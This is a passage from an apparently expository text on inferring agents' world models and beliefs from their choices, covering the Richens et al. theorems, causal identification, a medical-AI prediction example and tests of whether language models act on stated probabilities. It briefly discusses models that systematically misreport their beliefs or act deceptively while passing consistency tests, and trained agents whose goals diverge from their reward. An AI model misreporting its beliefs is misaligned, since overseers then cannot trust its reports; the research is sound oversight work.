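An observer may not need the agent's true reward to make a prediction. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) proves that if the environment and the discount factor stay the same, every reward that fits an agent's behaviour gives the same difference in value between any two policies. Shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so the change cancels in the difference. The observer can therefore use even an implausible reward, the logarithm of how often the agent takes each action, and still get the right difference. For the hiker, always going left is worth about 1 more than always going right, whether the reason is the views or the café.

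An observer can use the same reasoning to predict what an agent will do when an option disappears. Suppose a commuter walks to each of two stations equally often. At the first station, the commuter takes the bus 80% of the time and the tram 20%, and at the second the proportions are reversed. The city then cancels all the buses. Under the softmax rule, losing an option lowers the value of a state by minus the logarithm of the share that the other options had. The first station therefore loses $-\ln 0.2$, or 1.61, and the second loses $-\ln 0.8$, or 0.22. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second station is now worth 1.25 more than the first, and the commuter will walk there on 78% of days. The observer can predict this without knowing what the commuter likes about buses, trams or either station.

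These predictions still depend on the softmax rule, the discount factor and the commuter's beliefs, including the belief that the buses have gone. They also fail in general when an action starts to lead somewhere new, as when the landowner rerouted the paths. Even then, observing the agent in several environments may be enough to predict its choices. According to Rawat and Rust, *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that sufficiently varied environments guarantee correct predictions in a new one, even if they don't fully identify the reward.

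An agent's choices depend on where it expects each action to lead, so correcting a hiker's mistaken belief about where the paths go has the same effect on the hiker's choices as rerouting the paths. An observer can therefore predict what a misinformed hiker will do when one of the paths is closed, but not what the hiker will do after reading an accurate map.

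## Recovering an agent's model of the world when its goals are known

Inverse reinforcement learning takes as given where the agent expects each action to lead and infers what it wants. An observer who already knows what the agent wants can instead infer where it expects each action to lead, as in the study of tennis serves. If the observer can also choose and change the agent's goals, they need to assume much less about its beliefs than that study did.

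*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, an observer can work out the transition probabilities of its environment from its policy. The paper also gives a procedure for doing this from the agent's choices, without looking inside the agent or knowing how it was trained.

### Either-or goals

Take a robot in a building with a stiff door that opens on 30% of pushes. An observer who doesn't know this figure picks a number $k$ and gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

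- turn left, then push the door ten times and have it open *at most* $k$ times;
- turn right, then push the door ten times and have it open *more than* $k$ times.

The turn doesn't affect the door and only commits the robot to one half of the goal. The door closes again after each push, and the robot can take as long as it likes to come back. It has to push ten times whichever half it chooses, so it can't influence how often the door opens and does best by committing to the more likely half. As in Savage's method, the prize is the same for both halves, so the observer doesn't need to know how much the robot values it.

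The chance that the door opens at most $k$ times is

$$P(X\le k)=\sum_{r=0}^{k}\binom{10}{r}\,0.3^{r}\,0.7^{10-r}.$$

| $k$ | At most $k$ openings | More than $k$ openings | First turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Right |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Left |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Left |

The robot switches sides between $k=2$ and $k=3$. If it always picks the likelier half, the door's probability of opening must be between about 0.26 and 0.36, because with any other probability the robot wouldn't switch there.

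Let $n$ be the number of pushes and $k^*$ the smallest $k$ at which the robot chooses "at most", which is 3 here. Richens and colleagues' printed algorithm returns the estimate $(k^*-\tfrac12)/n$, or 0.25, while their proof of the general error bound uses $k^*/n$, or 0.3. The estimate of 0.25 is slightly outside the possible range, but the two differ by only $1/(2n)$, which hardly matters when $n$ is large. The observer can recover all the transition probabilities by repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome.

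The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and fixed rules, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. This last condition means the robot can always return to the door, so its chance of success depends only on the door.

### How accurate the recovered model is

Real agents don't always choose the likelier half, so the theorem allows for a failure rate $\delta$. An agent with this failure rate achieves each goal with at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible probability. The theorem also measures how complex a goal is by its *depth*, the number of steps that the agent must complete in order. The first turn counts as one step and each push as two, one for reaching the door and pushing it and one for the result. Ten pushes therefore make a goal of depth 21. For an agent that can handle goals up to depth $N$, the error in the estimate $\hat p$ of a probability $p$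 is at most

$$|\hat p-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(N-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For the door and a perfect robot, this is 0.145 at depth 21. Halving it requires goals about four times as deep, and reducing it to 0.01 requires 2,100 pushes. When the failure rate is low and the goals are deep, the error shrinks faster, roughly as $\delta/\sqrt N$ plus $1/N$.

A fairly high failure rate adds surprisingly little error. If the robot chose the wrong half at $k=2$, it would have a 38% chance of success instead of 62%. It would lose about 38% of the achievable chance, so any robot with a failure rate below that must switch exactly where a perfect robot does. A robot with a failure rate of 50% might switch at 2, 3 or 4. Even a failure rate of 90% only about triples the error bound, and deeper goals can offset that increase.

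The bound is less informative about rare events. For something that happens once in a thousand attempts, the error at depth 21 could be 0.01, ten times the probability. An agent can be good at such goals while knowing almost nothing about rare accidents, which may be what the observer most wants to learn about.

### Agents that don't look ahead

The goals must involve more than one step. Richens and colleagues consider a *myopic* agent, which pursues only goals about the next state and always takes the action most likely to achieve them. They prove that its choices put no limit on any transition probability. The same choices would also be optimal in a world where all actions had the same effects, and in that world each probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

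Suppose an agent that wants the door open right now pushes it instead of kicking it. The observer learns that pushing works at least as often as kicking, but both might work nearly always or almost never. An observer who already knew that kicking works half the time could conclude that pushing works at least half the time. The theorem assumes that the observer knows no such probability in advance. The either-or procedure doesn't need one, because it compares an event with its opposite and repeats the event to make finer comparisons.

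### An experiment with simulated agents

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering, and ten agents were trained separately for each amount of experience. The observer used a simpler kind of either-or goal, whose two options are a run of successes and a run of failures. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

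| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

To compare agents of different ability, Richens and colleagues found the greatest depth that each could handle with an average failure rate of 4%. The average error in the recovered model shrank in proportion to one over the square root of that depth, as the theoretical bound does. The theorem didn't guarantee this, because every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes the bound useless. A low average failure rate seems to have been enough for the error to shrink this way.

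Deeper goals hardly helped with the least experienced agents. These agents had tried each action in each state only about five times, so their own estimates were probably poor, and the procedure can't extract knowledge that an agent doesn't have. All the agents planned with an explicit model learned from experience. Because the procedure used only their choices, the experiment is a fair test of whether an observer can extract a model that is there. It doesn't test whether an agent trained without an explicit model would end up with one, and the evidence for that is the theorem.

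### The world, or the agent's idea of it

The theorem recovers the *true* probabilities because it assumes that the agent succeeds in the real world. Suppose the robot wrongly believes that the door opens on 60% of pushes. It then switches between $k=5$ and $k=6$. At $k=5$ it goes for "more than five openings", which it thinks has a 63% chance. The real chance is 5%, against 95% for five or fewer. The robot therefore fails at this goal 95% of the time, and we can no longer use the theorem to learn anything useful about the door. But the procedure still returns an estimate of about 0.6, which is what the robot believes.

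Richens and colleagues show that changing one assumption turns this into a theorem about beliefs. The agent no longer has to do nearly as well as possible in the real environment, only according to its own world model $M$:

$$P_M(\text{success}\mid\pi)\ \ge\ (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'}P_M(\text{success}\mid\pi').$$

The same procedure then recovers $M$, with the same error bound. This requires much less of the agent than Savage's conditions do. The agent only has to pick an action, not rank every possible act, and it may plan somewhat badly.

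The drawback is that the observer now assumes the agent has a world model. The original theorem assumes only that the agent is competent, and concludes that its policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment. Richens and colleagues add that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan, or what it knows in any deeper sense. Either version will probably satisfy an interpretationist, but a realist will want to find the model inside the agent.

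### Agents that act at random or can't see where they are

The original proof covers only agents that see the full state of their environment and never choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions.

The robot can hedge by choosing at random. If it tosses a coin to decide which way to turn, it achieves every either-or goal with probability one half, whatever $k$ is. Its failure rate is never above 50%, and the observer learns nothing about the door from its choices. Cifuentes proves that hedging can't hide the probability if the failure rate is below 50%. The observer can estimate it from which turn the robot makes more often. The error still shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, but it is larger than for a robot that never chooses at random.

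The result also extends to agents that can't see their surroundings. Even a robot that can't tell a door from a wall can reveal how often the door opens. Since there is no deadline, it can wander and push things at random until it has pushed the door ten times. It needs knowledge only for the first turn, and it may achieve the goal without noticing.

This works because the observer states the goals in terms of the door itself. If the goals mentioned only what the robot could see, and everything looked the same to it, the robot could achieve all of them perfectly without knowing anything about doors. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if the robot lost something by taking longer.

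Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. "At most three openings in ten pushes" covers 176 different sequences of results, but an either-or goal with two sequences is enough. The robot chooses whether to aim for the door opening on its next push or staying shut on each of its next $s$ pushes. If it believes each push has a 30% chance of opening the door, it gives three failures in a row a 34% chance and four a 24% chance, so it aims for the failures when $s=3$ and the opening when $s=4$. Only probabilities between 0.28 and 0.32 fit that switch, a narrower range than the ten pushes gave. With longer runs, the error shrinks in proportion to $\log n/n$, faster than in the original bound.

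### When someone interferes with the environment

Transition probabilities describe how an environment behaves when nobody interferes, so an observer may not be able to infer from them what the agent expects when someone does. Smoke usually means fire, but not if somebody has just switched on a smoke machine. A *causal model* also gives probabilities for what happens under such *interventions*, which set one part of the environment from outside without directly changing the rest.

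In 2024 Richens and Everitt proved that an agent's choices can reveal a causal model too. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains the idea with an agent that chooses between two treatments, where a hidden condition determines which one works. Suppose the first treatment cures 90% of patients with the condition and nobody else, and the second cures 60% of patients without it and nobody else. An experimenter sets the share of patients with the condition, $\alpha$, and tells the agent. The first treatment is better when $0.9\alpha$ is larger than $0.6(1-\alpha)$, so an agent that wants to cure as many patients as possible switches from the second to the first as $\alpha$ rises past $0.4$. An observer who knows the agent's goal and sees it switch there can infer that the agent believes the first treatment's cure rate among patients with the condition is 1.5 times the second's among patients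 without it.

Further interventions give further equations. According to Levine's account of the theorem, if an agent responds nearly optimally to a wide enough range of interventions, its responses almost always determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility. Perfectly optimal responses determine the model exactly. For the theorem to apply, the agent must know which intervention is in force, the observer must know the agent's utility, and the agent's decisions must not change the environment that determines that utility.

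Richens and colleagues conclude from the two theorems that coping with changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. To pursue any goal in an undisturbed building, an agent needs to know only how smoke and fire are correlated and what its own actions lead to. If somebody might interfere, it also needs to know whether fire causes smoke or smoke causes fire.

### Predicting a medical AI

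Most observers have seen an agent in only one environment and want to predict what it will do in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much such observers can predict. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility, that the observer can see this utility, and that the agent is *grounded*. An agent is grounded in an environment if its world model gives the right probabilities for what follows each decision there. The agent is *weakly predictable* after a change in environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one.

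In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Its goal is for as many patients as possible to recover. It has learned exactly what each treatment does in the population it was trained on.

| Share of all patients | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blood pressure, recover | 20% | 40% |
| Normal blood pressure, don't recover | 20% | 0% |
| Abnormal blood pressure, recover | 20% | 20% |
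| Abnormal blood pressure, don't recover | 40% | 40% |

In this population the AI prefers B, which cures 60% of patients, to A, which cures 40%. Now the hospital gives everyone a second drug that makes their blood pressure normal. Nothing changes for the 40% of patients whose blood pressure was already normal. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond to either treatment when their blood pressure is normal, so A might cure anywhere from 20% to 80% of all patients, and B anywhere from 40% to 100%.

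B's advantage over A is therefore at least 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and A's advantage over B is at least 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. The observer could rule out a treatment only if one of these figures were above zero. Bellot and colleagues give two complete causal models that agree on every number in the table. After the intervention, B cures 80% and A cures 20% in one model, while A cures 80% and B cures 40% in the other. The AI could have learned either model and would have behaved the same so far.

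In general, the observer can rule out a decision $d^*$ exactly when the worst case for some other decision $d$ is better than the best case for $d^*$. If utility is 1 for a recovery and 0 otherwise, and the intervention sets blood pressure to $z$, the condition is

$$P_d(\text{recovery},z)\ >\ P_{d^*}(\text{recovery},z)+1-P_{d^*}(z).$$

(If the AI also looks at another feature of the patient, the condition divides each side by the largest share of patients who could have that feature after the intervention.) The term $1-P_{d^*}(z)$ is the share of patients whose response nobody has seen. If 80% of patients already had normal blood pressure, and the cure rates among them were the same as before, B would cure at least 80% after the intervention and A at most 60%, so the observer could rule out A.

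More data from the same hospital would not narrow the range, but data from another environment might, if the AI is grounded there too. If the AI knows only that *something* about blood pressure has changed, and nobody knows how it interprets the change, the observer can never rule out any decision. Small errors in the AI's beliefs matter much less. When Bellot and colleagues let its probabilities differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 in total, the two figures fell only from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88.

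### What the AI believes about harm and fairness

An AI's beliefs about whether it harms people, or treats them unfairly, can depend on what it thinks would have happened otherwise. One common definition says that a treatment harms a patient if the patient would have done better under the alternative. Before the second drug arrives, each treatment cures a third of the patients with abnormal blood pressure. The AI might believe that both cure the same third, so that giving B instead of A harms nobody, or that they cure different people, so that B harms a third of these patients. Its choices are consistent with both beliefs and with any belief in between. Bellot and colleagues prove that an AI's behaviour limits its possible beliefs about harm to a range like this one, but generally doesn't determine which of them it holds.

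Beliefs about fairness can be even harder to determine. Under a definition that Bellot and colleagues adapt from earlier work, a decision is fair to a woman if it would have gone just as well for her had she been a man. Suppose a treatment cures 70% of women. The AI might believe that none of them, or all of them, would have recovered had they been men, so the recovery rate as men minus the rate as women could be anything from −0.7 to 0.3. Data on how men respond don't narrow this range, because they don't show what would have happened to these women.

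The range includes zero and is one unit wide whatever the cure rate, so the observer can never show from behaviour that the AI thinks its decisions are unfair, or that it thinks they are even roughly fair. This result depends on the definition of fairness. Under another definition, fairness depends on how average outcomes would differ if people's sex changed and everything else about them stayed fixed, and behaviour does limit what the AI can believe about that difference.

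### Does the agent pursue the goal?

All these inferences about beliefs rely on knowing the agent's goal. So what happens when the assumption about the goal is slightly wrong?

The robot might like turning right. If a right turn is worth 35% as much to it as achieving the goal, it will keep turning right until $k=4$, and the observer will overestimate how often it thinks the door opens. The observer can easily detect this by swapping the turns, so that a right turn stands for "at most". The same robot then switches at $k=2$, and the mismatch shows that it cares about more than the goal.

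Swapping the turns would not help if the robot cared *how* it achieved the goal. Suppose success is worth twice as much to it when it comes from the "more than $k$" half. With ten pushes, it switches at $k=4$, as would a robot with no such preference that puts the door's probability at 0.4. More pushes distinguish the two robots. With 1,000, the first switches at about 306 and the second at 400. A moderate stake in the outcome is therefore less of a problem here than in Mr Smith's bets, where the observer had only one operation to ask about.

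But a preference that grows with the number of pushes can completely hide a wrong belief. Suppose a robot puts the probability that the door opens at 0.4, and values success 36% less for each push on which the door opened. However many pushes the observer asks for, this robot makes the same choices as one that believes 0.3 and doesn't care how it succeeds. This is the same reweighting as in Mr Smith's case. Such a robot would be very odd, but only an assumption about its goals rules it out.

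An observer who wants to know about the real door, rather than the robot's beliefs, doesn't have to know what the robot wants. The theorem requires only that the robot succeeds, and Richens and colleagues point out that competence can be measured. The observer can let the robot finish some of its attempts, chosen at random so that it always has a reason to turn the right way. But anyone who watches these attempts will see the door open on 30% of pushes and will no longer need to infer this from the robot's choices. Richens and colleagues hope to use the method on AI systems that understand their environment better than their supervisors do. In such cases the supervisors may be unable to check whether the system has succeeded, so they would have to assume that it is as competent there as in the cases they can check.

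For trained AI systems, the observer may also be wrong about the goal. Levine notes that agents trained on a reward often don't adopt it as their goal, especially in conditions unlike those in training. Bellot and colleagues calculate how this affects predictions about the medical AI. If the AI has its own measure of health, which also shows a recovery at least 90% of the time when the official measure does, the two figures fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, both figures fall to −1, the lowest possible value, and the AI's record with its original patients doesn't help predict which treatment it will choose.

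## Do language models act on the probabilities they state?

Most of the methods so far infer a belief by assuming something about what the agent wants, and that assumption is hard to justify for a language model. But a language model will also state a probability when asked, so an observer can check whether its choices fit that probability, just as one might check whether a forecaster who announces a 90% chance of rain takes an umbrella.

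*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for calling something inside a model a belief. A candidate can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

- *Accuracy*: it is mostly right where the model ought to be right, for instance about common facts.
- *Coherence*: it survives rewording, and a high value for "Paris is in France" comes with a low one for "Paris is not in France".
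- *Uniformity*: the same way of reading it works for cities, numbers and job candidates.
- *Use*: the model relies on it, as one would rely on a belief, in deciding what to write.

An inner state can be accurate and coherent without being the model's own belief. For example, a state that tracks what most Westerners believe would be accurate on any list of settled facts, and could be coherent too. The standard of use adds that a belief should affect the model's choices. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a rainy walk. An experimenter edits the inner state that seems to encode "umbrellas keep people dry", pushing it towards "false", and the model now recommends a newspaper. That is evidence that the model was using the state as a belief. But it is generally hard to say how a model should use a belief without knowing its goals, because true beliefs help both honest and deceptive models,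 which will write different things.

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone can reveal a model's beliefs, because nobody can really pay a model for a good forecast, and it might not care about the money. They therefore recommend looking inside the model, which the next section covers. Other researchers have still relied on behaviour, but tried to infer beliefs without assuming what the model wants.

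### A test that needs no utility function

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, ask a model for the probability that a patient is ill. They ask for its diagnosis in a separate conversation, so that the first answer can't influence the second. They then test two conditions.

The first is *sufficiency*. Take all the patients for whom the model states 30%, and suppose it diagnoses half of them as ill and half as healthy. If 30% is really its belief about each of them, only chance can explain why it treated them differently, so illness should be equally common in both halves. If 45% of the first half turn out to be ill and only 15% of the second, something about the patients guided the diagnoses that the stated 30% left out. In this sense the model knows more than it says. Written out, the condition is

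$$a \perp \theta \mid p,$$

meaning that once the observer knows the stated probability $p$, the action $a$ carries no further information about the truth $\theta$.

No utility function can explain a failure if the value of a diagnosis depends only on whether the patient is ill, as Yamin and colleagues assume. A utility function that heavily penalizes missed illnesses may lead a model to diagnose more people as ill, but it gives the model no reason to pick out the right ones among patients it considers equally likely to be ill. Without the assumption, a utility function could explain any pattern of diagnoses, for example by rewarding the diagnosis of smokers. A model can pass even if its stated probabilities are inaccurate, such as when only 10% of the patients at a stated 30% are ill.

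The second condition, *monotonicity*, is that actions shift in order as the stated probability rises. Let $d_a$ be how much more action $a$ is worth when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy, and let $q_a(p)$ be how often the model takes that action at a stated probability of $p$. For any $p$ below $p'$,

$$\sum_a q_a(p)\,d_a\ \le\ \sum_a q_a(p')\,d_a.$$

The observer only needs to know whether any values of $d_a$ fit the model's choices, not what those values are. Suppose a model diagnoses illness more often when it states a 40% probability of illness than when it states 20%, but less often at 60% than at 40%, and its rate of refusing to decide is the same at all three. The rise from 20% to 40% requires a diagnosis of illness to be worth relatively more when the patient is ill, and the fall from 40% to 60% requires the opposite, so no values fit.

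Both conditions hold for any agent that roughly maximises expected utility, including softmax agents and others whose choices are partly random. Yamin and colleagues also prove a converse, that if a model's stated probabilities and choices meet both conditions, some near-rational agent that truly held those probabilities would have produced the same data.

Passing the tests is still weak evidence that the model holds the stated belief. A model that names random numbers and diagnoses by coin toss passes the first test, because its choices carry no information. A model that systematically misreports its beliefs can pass both. If it always doubles the odds, for example, the stated probability contains the same information as the belief and rises whenever the belief does, so the tests can't detect the exaggeration. The same ambiguity arises in Mr Smith's bets, where an observer could double the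 odds and adjust the utilities to match.

### Four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues ran the tests on structural heart disease, diabetes, colic in crying infants and fever in children. The first two tasks used real patient data, and the other two used probability models built by a paediatric expert. For each task they sampled 200 cases and asked the language model about each case five times. It could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

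All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test. To see by how much, Yamin and colleagues trained one program to predict the true condition from the stated probability alone, and another from both the probability and the model's decision. The table shows how much adding the decision reduced the squared error.

| Model | Heart disease | Colic | Fever | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
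| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 10% | 7% | 2% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22% | −3% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15% | 11% | 5% | 30% |

(A negative figure means the decision made the prediction worse.) Yamin and colleagues call the discrepancies small for the strongest models. That is fair for three of the tasks but less so for heart disease, although the estimates there are imprecise (the 95% interval for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning is 1% to 32%).

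Some of these failures may reflect noise rather than withheld information. When Yamin and colleagues repeated the same question about the same patient, the stated probabilities had a standard deviation of about ten percentage points. Variation this large will obscure some of the information behind a stated probability, even if that probability is based on the model's belief. The figures near zero are also ambiguous, because when a model defers on almost every patient, its decisions reveal almost nothing about its beliefs.

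The models did better on monotonicity. In nine of the 16 combinations, their choices clearly shifted in the same direction at every step as the stated probability rose. Six more were consistent with a weaker version that allows no shift at some steps, and only Llama on fever clearly violated it.

A model can act on its stated probabilities even if they don't fit together, so it can have what Herrmann and Levinstein call use without what they call coherence. For example, the probability that a patient has heart disease should equal the average of the probabilities for each possible age group, weighted by how likely each group is. All four models typically broke rules like this by much more than a simple statistical program did, and the models that did well on the first two tests were not reliably better at following them.

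### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

If a model states its belief with some noise, it makes more sense to treat the stated probability as one measurement of the belief than as the belief itself. Smolin and Wilder took this approach. They asked nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, 16 questions about each case and tested whether a single hidden number per case could account for all the answers.

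The experiments used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model considered whether to screen a patient for chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and judged one of the players. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

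Three of the questions asked how likely something was: as a number, on a five-point scale and as a choice of range. The other 13 asked for decisions. One was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The rest came in matched sets of three, like this one:

- screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%;
- decide whether to screen, given that missing a case is four times as bad as screening a healthy person;
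- accept or decline a bet that wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

An agent that maximises its expected score should say yes to all three if its belief is above 20%. The thresholds for other sets are 5%, 10% and 33.3%.

Smolin and Wilder assume that each case has a hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, and that the chance of a yes to question $j$ follows

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{yes}_j)}{\Pr(\text{no}_j)}=\alpha_j+\beta_j\ln\frac{z}{1-z},\qquad \beta_j>0.$$

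Each question has its own threshold and its own amount of noise, but a higher $z$ always makes a yes more likely. The stated probability varies randomly around $z$. The researchers estimated $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ on one group of cases. For new cases, they inferred $z$ from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then inferred $z$ from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers.

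For highly capable models, the predictions ranked 80–95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60–90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable, and the scores broadly rose with general capability. The strongest models came close to a sharp threshold, answering no below some value of $z$ and yes above it.

The formula also predicted decisions on new kinds of question. Smolin and Wilder fitted it to two of the three framings, such as thresholds and costs, and predicted decisions in the third. They did the same with the three domains, and then combined the two tests. For the most capable models, the ranking stayed nearly perfect and the predictions explained about 60–80% of the variation. The predictions were considerably less accurate for weaker models.

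An observer doesn't need all 16 answers to predict what a model will do. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the improvement over chance that the other answers gave together. This result is more favorable to simply asking the model than the medical tests might suggest, but the two are compatible because a stated probability can predict most of what a model does and still leave out something about the patient.

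The hidden number depends partly on the reasoning the model happens to write. Smolin and Wilder took 30 cases in each domain, had two models write out their reasoning five times for each case, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences in the reasoning. Predictions were also more accurate when the observed answers and the predicted ones followed the same reasoning. An observer who asks for a probability in one conversation and watches the decision in another may therefore be comparing two somewhat different beliefs.

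### A stated 60% and a refused bet

Suppose a model states a 60% probability for an event but refuses a bet that would win 2 points if the event happened and lose 1 point otherwise. The bet gains points on average whenever the probability is above one third, and at 60% it gains 0.8. If the model believes the 60% figure, refusing makes sense only if losing one point matters more than one and a half times as much to it as winning two. The refusal doesn't by itself show that the model has no particular belief about the event.

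That conclusion is too strong. Suppose the model reliably accepts 2:1 bets when it states 70% or more and refuses them below that. An observer could predict its bets perfectly from the stated number, so the number evidently measures something that guides the model's choices, even though it doesn't work as a probability in the way the bet requires. The evidence would be more damaging if the model accepted the bet as often at a stated 20% as at 80%.

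The observer still has to explain why the threshold is 70% instead of 33%. The model might be loss-averse, or it might state 70% when it is only about one-third confident. Either would produce the same 2:1 bets. But the prompt that tells the model to act if the probability is at least 33.3% involves no winnings or losses. If the model still acts only when it states at least 70% under that prompt, loss aversion is not the reason.

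Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models' thresholds differed between equivalent framings and were often higher when the choice was framed as a bet. This looks more like a reaction to the word "bet" than a consistent distortion in how the models state probabilities. In the strongest models, these differences largely disappeared and the thresholds were close to the instructed ones. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models may have degrees of belief without holding them as probabilities. That also seems a reasonable description of a person who is "fairly sure" of something but has never thought about what odds to accept.

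### Could a hidden number fit anything?

A single number can store any amount of information in its digits. For example, 0.0110100111010011 could record yes-or-no answers to 16 questions, and a flexible enough formula could recover them all. Wilder makes the general point in *do llms have beliefs* that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences can rationalise any behaviour, as Armstrong and Mindermann's contrived planners could.

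Smolin and Wilder's formula is much less flexible than that. The chance of a yes can only rise with $z$, so the formula can't read off digits, and each decision question has only two adjustable values. The predictions are also for new cases and answers that weren't used to infer $z$. The test can fail, and it partly did for the weaker models. If the formula succeeded because of its flexibility, a more flexible version should do better, but neither a second hidden number nor a curve with more bends noticeably improved the predictions in any domain.

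A more serious worry is that $z$ might measure something other than belief. A score for how unhealthy a patient looks would also rise and fall with the answers to all the kidney questions. The transfer tests count against this because they require $z$ to have the right scale as well as the right order: halving the odds at which the model should act must change its choices exactly as much as doubling the odds represented by $z$. A score for unhealthiness would pass only if it were already scaled like the probability of disease.

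A realist could still object that a model that consistently pretended to hold a belief would give the same 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic can accept all their results and deny that the models believe anything.

### Bets that go against the stated belief

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found much less favourable results in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*. They asked seven models about open questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether a leading AI company would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They then gave each model the market's probability and a budget, and told it to bet in line with its beliefs to maximise a stated utility function.

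A model that gives an event a 70% chance when the market probability is 50% should bet on it. No model chose the side that matched its stated belief more than 79% of the time in any condition, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini often bet against their stated beliefs in a majority of cases. With logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best bet than not betting would have been. Most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin, so they weren't simply unable to do the arithmetic.

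The models saw the market's probability only when they bet, and could have treated it as evidence. A model that starts at 70% and sees a market probability of 50% might reasonably lower its estimate to 55%, which would justify a smaller bet. It wouldn't justify betting on the other side, because the new evidence should move the model's estimate towards the market's, not past it. The instructions also described the market as fair. A model that took this to mean the market's probability was exactly right would have no reason to prefer either side, and might choose one arbitrarily. But each model mostly chose the same sides under both utility functions, with a correlation of about 85–90%, so something consistent was guiding the bets that the stated probabilities didn't capture.

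Differences in design probably explain part of the contrast with Smolin and Wilder.

| | Pal and colleagues | Smolin and Wilder |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Seven, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Nine, including GPT-5.6 Terra |
| Belief | Stated number, or the model's probabilities for a one-letter answer | Hidden number inferred from several answers |
| What counts as a match | The side that maximises the stated utility | An answer that the fitted formula predicts |
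| Information | Market price appears only with the bet | Same case description for every question |

The third row matters most. A model that took a 2:1 bet only when it stated a probability of at least 70% would score well in Smolin and Wilder's main test, which estimates the model's threshold, but badly in Pal and colleagues' test, which assumes the correct threshold. Model strength matters too, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was a strong model when Pal and colleagues tested it, and Smolin and Wilder included no Gemini models. Nobody has yet run both designs on the same models and questions.

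In another experiment, Pal and colleagues asked the models for the probability that a patient had diabetes, then revealed more test results and asked again. They compared the second answer with what Bayes' rule required, given the models' own estimates of how likely those results were. The typical gap ranged from about 24 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gap may arise only because the models are bad at estimating how likely a set of test results is. But for every model except GPT-4o, the second answer also predicted the diagnosis less accurately than the first, and errors in those estimates can't explain that.

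Pal and colleagues also told models that their answers were wrong, to test whether they would give up uncertain answers more readily than confident ones. On a scale from −1 (perfectly backwards) to 1 (perfectly consistent), GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.44. Llama scored −0.89 on one set of factual questions, meaning that it was almost always more likely to abandon an answer the more confident it was.

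### The belief–action gap

When an agent makes a bad choice, it may lack information or fail to act on the information it has. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to measure the two separately. Suppose an agent thinks a goal is to its left with 70% probability and to its right with 30%. Moving towards the goal is worth 1 and moving away is worth 0. If the agent moves right, it expects to get 0.3. It would expect 0.7 if it moved left, and 1 if it knew where the goal was. Its expected regret of 0.7 therefore consists of 0.4 from acting against its belief and 0.3 from not knowing where the goal is.

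In general, let $v(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $E$ be the average over states, weighted by the agent's belief. The regret is

$$\underbrace{\max_b E[v(s,b)]-E[v(s,a)]}_{\text{belief–action gap}}+\underbrace{E\Bigl[\max_b v(s,b)\Bigr]-\max_b E[v(s,b)]}_{\text{value of information}}.$$

Okcu and colleagues applied this to gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, as it moved through a grid to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They estimated its beliefs by applying classifiers to its internal activity, and its values by applying inverse reinforcement learning to its moves. They did this for moves it made immediately and for moves it made after reasoning.

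| Average over 3,194 decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
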